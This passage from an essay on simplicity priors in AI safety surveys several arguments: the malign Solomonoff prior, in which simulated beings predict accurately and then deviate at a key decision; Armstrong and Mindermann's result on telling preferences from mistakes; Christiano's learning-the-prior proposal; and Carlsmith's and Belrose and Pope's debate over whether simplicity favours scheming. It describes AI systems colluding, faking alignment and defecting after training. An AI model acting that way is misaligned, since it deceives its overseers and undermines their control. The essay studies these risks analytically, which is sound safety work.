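In these theories, a preference for simplicity also affects how agents treat one another. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe has to state the program only once, so it can be nearly 1,000 bits shorter than a description of a universe with two unrelated agents of that size. The prior therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble the agent using it, and that agent treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. It cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against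 an exact copy of itself. Such cooperation would be welcome in agents that negotiate on people's behalf, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists collusion between copies of an AI among the dangers of advanced systems.

These results answer much of Soares and Fallenstein's question about which environments to consider and what prior to put on them. But the prior still depends on the choice of universal computer, and nobody can build the oracles.

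### Does success in science answer the case from safety?

Soares accepted in advance that AI could become highly capable without a theory of good reasoning, so a high score on a physics benchmark is no evidence against his position. He was concerned with what people can know about such a system. In the monitoring equipment example, a system that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm would do equally well on every test in which the equipment works, so those tests could not show which system people had built. Scientific benchmarks have a similar limit because they measure performance on questions that somebody can check.

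The success of these systems does weaken the plan that went with the argument. The MIRI agenda called for the theory to come before the systems, but very capable systems now exist without it. Either the theory would have to explain networks that nobody built according to it, which Dewey doubted it could do, or developers would have to switch to something like a Scientist AI, which would have to compete with systems that already work.

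The safety argument gives people a good reason to want an explicit prior, because the guardrail theorem needs one. But the theorem does not require the prior to favour simplicity or to be right for every subject, so the safety argument does not support all four claims about simplicity either. For a guardrail in a chemical plant, engineers could list the ways an accident might happen and give each a weight they are prepared to defend. The guarantee would then depend on whether the true explanation was on their list.

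## Where a simplicity prior could mislead an AI

A guardrail that weighs theories of harm works only if its prior gives the true theory a reasonable weight. Some alignment researchers fear that a preference for short descriptions could instead give most of the weight to a theory that is short, fits all the data, and fails just when someone relies on it. The best-known argument for this fear concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets it out step by step.

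### Programs with agents inside them

Xu begins with a joke programming language that works like Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. Writing a 1,000-letter Python program directly in this language would take 10,000 letters. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so a programmer can type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by the ordinary program in quotation marks, in about 1,040 characters. If the joke language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

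A short program that predicts our world might also do so indirectly. Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a camera will record. The straightforward hypothesis specifies the laws of physics, the universe's starting conditions and instructions for locating the camera. Those instructions may be long because the universe is vast. Another program could simulate a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and study universes like ours. If those beings send predictions about our camera to the program's output, that program also predicts what the camera will record.

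The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for as long as needed. Xu estimates that the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes about 6 bytes to specify in the most compact language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction about which cell to read and how often. To be safe, he puts the total at between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu bases them on the small size of known patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, which are far from intelligent.

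The beings might discover that their own physics is simple, and conclude that anyone using a simplicity prior gives their universe a high weight. If they wanted to influence other universes, they would look for the places in their universe that a short program is most likely to read, and put their predictions there. At first the predictions would have to be accurate, because a program loses weight when its predictions are wrong. Once an important decision depended on the next prediction, the beings would choose whichever prediction led to the outcome they wanted.

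The beings could also choose where to compete. They have no reason to predict well for users whose universal computer gives the beings' universe a long description, or for decisions that don't matter. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable computer, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the beings would gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of description.

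Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates need not be longer than one that never deviates, because it contains no instruction to deviate. The program specifies only some physics, a starting pattern and a cell to read, and the deviation follows from what the beings it simulates decide to do.

Solomonoff's loss bound offers little protection here. Suppose the beings' program is 30 bits shorter than the straightforward one. As long as both predict correctly, the odds stay at about a billion to one in favour of the beings' program. When the important decision comes, the predictor gives the truth a probability of about one in a billion, a loss of 30 bits. It then abandons the beings' program, and its total loss is still within the bound. The theorem limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong but not when, so the beings in this story can time the error to coincide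 with the important decision.

### Which step fails

Michael Cohen, a co-author of the guardrail theorem, replied in 2021 that the beings could not control the output. He pictures each program as a machine with working tapes, on which the simulated universe runs, and a separate output tape that the machine writes but never reads, so nothing the beings can observe depends on the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine runs the same universe and writes a 0. One of his examples has 80 output rules, each of which could be "write 0", "write 1" or "write nothing". There are 3^80, or about 10^38, possible sets of rules, and the beings have no evidence about which is the real one. Cohen thinks their best plan for keeping their universe's weight is to carry on as normal, since whatever they have been doing has worked so far.

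Christiano answered that the beings could act on many guesses about the output rules without knowing them, for instance by causing physical events that some sets of rules would record. He is confident that the fraction of machines that would output the intended message, though tiny, is much larger than the fraction that happen to record a particular camera on Earth. He added that a civilisation could decide to make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would add about 7 bits to the length of the hypothesis. Cohen objected that beings who pursue goals sensibly do not choose their projects at random, and that Christiano's argument depends on several such departures from sensible behaviour. Comparing the two fractions is the right way to settle the matter, but neither Christiano nor Cohen calculated either one.

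In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the beings could predict what a user of the prior will do. The beings live inside a computable program, and the Solomonoff prior is not computable, so they cannot calculate its forecasts or simulate someone who relies on them. Although this rules out an exact simulation, the beings might still reason roughly about the prior, as people do, and that might be enough to recognise an important decision.

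Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, questions whether the beings' hypothesis would outweigh the straightforward one. He had once thought that if the prior gives simulations serious weight, people should too, so there is no attack. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. People expect their observations to come from an inhabited planet and not from the inside of a star. The predictor starts without that assumption, so the straightforward hypothesis needs extra bits to locate a planet with a camera. The beings simulate only decision makers, so their hypothesis doesn't need most of those bits. This results from treating the learner as separate from its world, the problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised.

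But Wyeth still thinks the beings face many obstacles. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life without detailed instructions. It must also do so early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. It needs a lot of spare computing power. The beings must want to influence other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want something else. Their hypothesis also loses weight over time. If it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred important moments at which they might intervene, it loses half its weight once fifty have passed without intervention. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

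### Asking for probabilities

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the danger has little to do with the Solomonoff prior. He imagines an honest oracle that predicts the results of decisions. People ask it whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of having gone to war with hostile aliens or of having given in to them. The oracle reasons that simulating an oracle takes little compute, so most oracles in its position are probably simulated. It then concludes that the simulators are likely to reward the answer that favours the aliens.

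Suppose the oracle assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being in the real world, where the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2. In the simulations, the president always approves of giving in and never of war. The overall probability of approval is then about 0.1% for war and 99.9% for giving in, so the oracle's forecast favours giving in.

But the decision matters far more if it is real. If we count the real outcome as a million times as important as a simulated one, war scores 0.001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000, or 900, and giving in scores about 201. Matolcsi rejects the premise that people should decide by the probability of a good result alone. They should ask for an expected value, which weights each possibility by what is at stake in it.

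This helps with decisions more than with science. Someone asking whether the fifth number will be 15 or 16 wants a probability and has no obvious stakes to weight it by. Matolcsi himself says that probably none of this will matter in the real world for some time, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

### The same argument without the formal prior

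Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues in a review published with Xu's essay that the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that meets three conditions. The AI prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of simulators exist and what they want. It can make these estimates by thinking about universes in general, without running any other universe. If she is right, a neural network with a learned preference for simplicity could be vulnerable too.

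A commenter replied that people are motivated by vivid, concrete things, and that no argument about simulators would persuade the commenter to stab a family member. Kosoy answered that people accept counterintuitive acts, such as surgery, when they believe the acts will help, and that some have acted strangely because they expected a god to reward or punish them.

A commenter on Wyeth's essay expects the first superintelligent systems to reason with rough heuristics and to dismiss such schemes for the same reasons people do. That may be right, but it would be hard to check in advance because nobody has written the heuristics down. Engineers who list the ways an accident could happen in a chemical plant are more reliably protected, because their list doesn't include hypotheses about simulated civilisations. The argument is a reason to avoid priors that cover every program, but not a formal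 prior over a limited set of theories.

One could also limit the programs' running time. Another commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes giving equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain number of steps. This predictor is computable and keeps a version of the loss bound. But simulating our own universe would also take far too many steps, so the limit excludes the straightforward hypothesis along with the beings. The predictor would have to rely on whatever fast program happened to work, and a critic replied that this program might be a reasoner with its own goals. The bound would not reveal those goals, because the reasoner could predict accurately until a wrong answer served them.

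### A preference and its opposite

An AI meant to help people needs a theory of what they want. It could try to infer one from what they do, but people make mistakes, so not every choice reveals a preference. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that Occam's razor can't separate preferences from mistakes.

They explain a person's behaviour with two parts. The reward R is how much the person wants each outcome, and the planner p is the rule the person uses to turn rewards into choices. The policy π is the pattern of those choices across all situations. A planner and a reward explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

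Suppose Ana always orders tea instead of coffee. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted order | What an AI maximising the reward would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea | Tea |
| Choose the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Always choose tea | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The second pair reverses both signs of the first. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of whatever reward it receives and then proceeds as p would, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

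(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Flipping both signs works for every planner and every reward. The two pairs make identical predictions about all Ana's choices, including those nobody has seen yet. A fifth number could decide between doubling and the cake rule, but no data on her behaviour can decide between these pairs, because the likelihood ratio is always 1. The pairs are also almost equally complex, since flipping two signs takes only a few bits. An AI that adopted the reversed pair and tried to maximise Ana's reward would do what she wanted least.

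In the third pair, the planner ignores the reward. For a real person, such a planner would have to contain the entire policy, so it would be slightly longer than the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the correct pair to be longer still, because it also contains information about which choices are mistakes. Someone might pay more for chocolate because it tastes better, which is a preference, or because they happened to hear a high number first, which is a mistake known as anchoring. The policy includes both payments but doesn't identify which one is a mistake.

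Designers could rule out the always-tea planner and its close relatives with a couple of extra bits. According to Armstrong, other pairs almost as useless would then take their place. Excluding all of those would in effect mean specifying the correct pair by hand.

### Kokotajlo's comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the same argument would undermine physics. The laws of nature and the universe's starting conditions together produce its history, just as a planner and a reward together produce a policy. A contrived "law" that ignores the starting conditions and outputs the whole history would produce the same result. Many people still believe that, with enough data, we could use Occam's razor to find the real laws.

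They could be right if the shortest program for the history uses the real laws, because the contrived law would then have to contain that program and a little more. Kokotajlo suggests that the shortest program for a person's policy might also work by applying the person's real planner to their real reward. The always-tea kind of planner would then have to contain the correct pair, so it would be longer. He also objects to the step from "contains more information" to "is more complex", because a short rule can settle more questions than the data it produces. He doesn't claim that the correct pair is the simplest, only that Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown otherwise.

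Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and that they could succeed with complete data and unlimited intelligence. But someone who knew every choice Ana would ever make would still have to decide which to call mistakes. In Armstrong's view, the division into planner and reward is a way of interpreting people, not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different starting conditions, which they can't learn from the actual history alone.

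Another commenter argued that many divisions must be about as complex as the correct one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the correct one were the simplest. Kokotajlo pointed out that Occam's razor doesn't pick at random among similar theories. A theory with a needless complication is longer than the same theory without it, so a search for the shortest theory will find the plain version first.

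Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive about planners that contain the whole policy, but it gives little protection against the reversed pair. At best, the correct pair is shorter by the few bits needed to flip the signs. If the difference were ten bits, a prior of 2^−length would favour the correct pair by about 1,000 to 1, but a change of language can easily reverse a difference that small. Many optimisation programs minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language built around minimisation, the shortest explanation of Ana's behaviour might be that she minimises some quantity, and an AI that mistook that quantity for her reward would bring coffee.

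Kokotajlo also suspects the razor is insufficient for a different reason. The simplest account of how a brain produces behaviour might have many parts, rather than one for planning and another for reward. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should respect and which it should improve on.

People often attribute preferences to one another, usually with some success. Armstrong attributes this to a shared theory of mind, a sense of how other people think, which makes the correct division feel simple even though nobody knows how to write it as code. An AI that has learned this sense from people could do better here than one with a general simplicity prior. The improvement would come from what it had learned about people, as Sober and Norton would expect. A learned judgement that rewarded only accurate prediction and simplicity would have the same problem as the formal prior.

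### Learning the prior from people

Christiano also worries that training an ordinary neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, one that differs from what a thoughtful person would believe before seeing the data. As a result, networks need more examples than people do, and they generalize in ways people might not endorse. He considers this a safety problem.

A simplicity prior could mislead an AI on questions whose answers people cannot check. A network that people reward for good answers might learn either of two rules: give true answers, or give the answers that look best to people. When people can check an answer, the true one is also the one that looks best, so the training data fit both rules. The second rule may well be simpler, since it involves only things that people can observe, and a simplicity prior would then favor it.

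The other reason resembles the malign prior argument. If a network's own prior is poor, the easiest way for it to predict well may be to develop an internal reasoner with a better prior. That reasoner might predict well only to serve some other goal, and behave differently once training is over.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to give the system people's prior. Suppose there is a large set D of questions x with known answers y, and the system will have to answer questions of a different kind. People write or evaluate a background text, Z, which might contain facts, rules of thumb and estimates of important quantities. The system searches for the text that maximises

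log Prior(Z) + sum over all (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, Z)

Here Prior(Z) is the probability people assign to the text Z on its own merits, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they assign to the answer y if they assume the text is true. The formula is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, so the winning text is the one people would find most probable if they could read all of D.

No one could read billions of examples, but a person can judge a single question using Z. Networks learn to imitate these judgements, which makes the search feasible. People then use the text selected by the search to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate those answers and answers the rest. The network only has to generalize between questions of the same kind. People's judgement, rather than the network's bias, determines how the lessons of D apply to the new questions.

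Suppose the task is to name the breeds of dogs in photographs, and every husky in D is standing in snow. One text says that dogs in snow are huskies. Another says that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. If both texts give the known labels the same probability, the second term of the formula is the same for both. If people consider the second text a hundred times as probable as the first, it wins by log 100, or about 4.6. The system will then recognise a husky on a beach, whereas an ordinary network might have learned to look for snow.

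Christiano's objective contains an explicit prior but no measure of simplicity. People can give the snow rule a low probability because they know that dogs move around. The method therefore feeds heuristic judgements into a formal calculation. The worry behind the method concerns learned preferences at least as much as formal ones.

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later critical review of the idea, focuses on the text Z. To compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to contain everything useful that the network could have learned from D. That might fill a library, so Christiano suggested that AI systems could summarise the relevant parts or debate them in front of a human judge. About a year later, he wrote that Z would probably have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the same problem, thought Z would likely end up being a network's weights.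 People can't read weights directly, so they would first need tools for interpreting networks, and the method was supposed to avoid that need.

Judging the probability of a long text is also hard. If Z makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 0.004%. Real statements depend on one another, and a person can consider only a few at a time. Checking small groups does not solve the problem, as a four-sided die shows. In each row of this table, every statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two of them are true together with a probability of 1/4:

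| First statement | Second statement | Third statement | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roll is 1 or 2 | The roll is 1 or 3 | The roll is 1 or 4 | 1/4 |
| The roll is 1 or 2 | The roll is 1 or 3 | The roll is 2 or 3 | 0 |

A judge who looked only at the probabilities of single statements and pairs could not tell a plausible text from an impossible one, and the same can happen with larger groups of statements. An AI arguing for a bad text could cite a long list of correct probabilities and still mislead the judge.

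Imitation also doesn't remove every danger from the final network. Suppose the network trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions by itself. If each answer it gives has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepts this and says that other methods have to deal with such rare failures, while his own is meant to make sure people are at least rewarding the right behaviour on average.

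### Whether simplicity favours scheming

Scheming is one way for a network to behave well in training for the wrong reason. A schemer has aims its designers didn't intend, understands that it is in training, and cooperates so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines several arguments for expecting scheming, including one from simplicity that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger developed.

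An AI that sincerely pursues the goal its designers specified must have that goal or one close to it, and that goal may be complicated. A schemer, which only pretends to pursue the specified goal in order to gain power, can have almost any long-term goal, because power is useful for most of them. The simplest of these goals is probably simpler than the one the designers wanted, so training that favours simple models could favour a schemer.

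Carlsmith first considers three meanings of "simple". One is the length of the program someone would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, but that length depends on the language. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He finds this more useful because the network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other tasks. He sets aside the third, in which "simpler" just means "more probable in advance", because the argument would then assume what it is meant to prove.

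He then estimates how much of a model's capacity a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even that is too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward to deceive its trainers. It can save parameters only on specifying which concept its goal refers to. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

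Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Under a formal prior of 2^−length, 50 bits would multiply the odds by about 10^15. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to such a prior, and 50 parameters in a trillion may affect the outcome far less. But Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a function in a small network falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. Their result doesn't settle the question, because they measured functions rather than goals, but it is a reason not to judge the advantage by its share of the model's capacity.

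A scheming model also has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop, and this extra reasoning may need more parameters than a simpler goal saves. Carlsmith points out that, by the same argument, very strong selection for simple goals might give a model that had learned to collect gold coins the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe, just because hydrogen is easy to specify. He doubts this would happen. One could reply that concepts which matter in training are easier for the model to turn into goals, but this would also favour the designers' goal and the reward, since both matter in training too.

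Strong selection for simplicity might even discourage scheming. A schemer cooperates to preserve its goal, which doesn't work if training will keep replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be very small.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a related argument that scheming is likely because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They reply that the same reasoning implies that networks will overfit. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than work on both, yet trained networks usually work on both. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility and leads to well-known paradoxes.

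In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, when the target function was simple, the trained network did much better on new inputs than a function chosen at random from those that fitted its training data.

But if networks avoid overfitting because they prefer simple functions, we still need to know whether that preference makes training more likely to produce schemers. Belrose and Pope object that a preference for simplicity would also lead to overfitting, since a model could fit the training data and give the same constant answer to everything else. Carlsmith replies that such a function isn't simple, because it follows different rules on the training data and elsewhere, so it needs a way to distinguish training data from other inputs.

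That reply is right about overfitting, but it doesn't rule out schemers. A schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, and its behaviour changes because it reasons that the situation has changed. Nobody has to add an instruction to deviate, just as with the beings in Xu's simulated universe.

The scheming argument applies to the bias of the training process, whether or not anyone has written that bias down, and doesn't depend on how the finished AI judges scientific hypotheses. Designers could give the AI a formal prior for its research, or let it use its own heuristics, without changing which goals training favours. A scheming AI could apply a published prior perfectly in every experiment that people could check.
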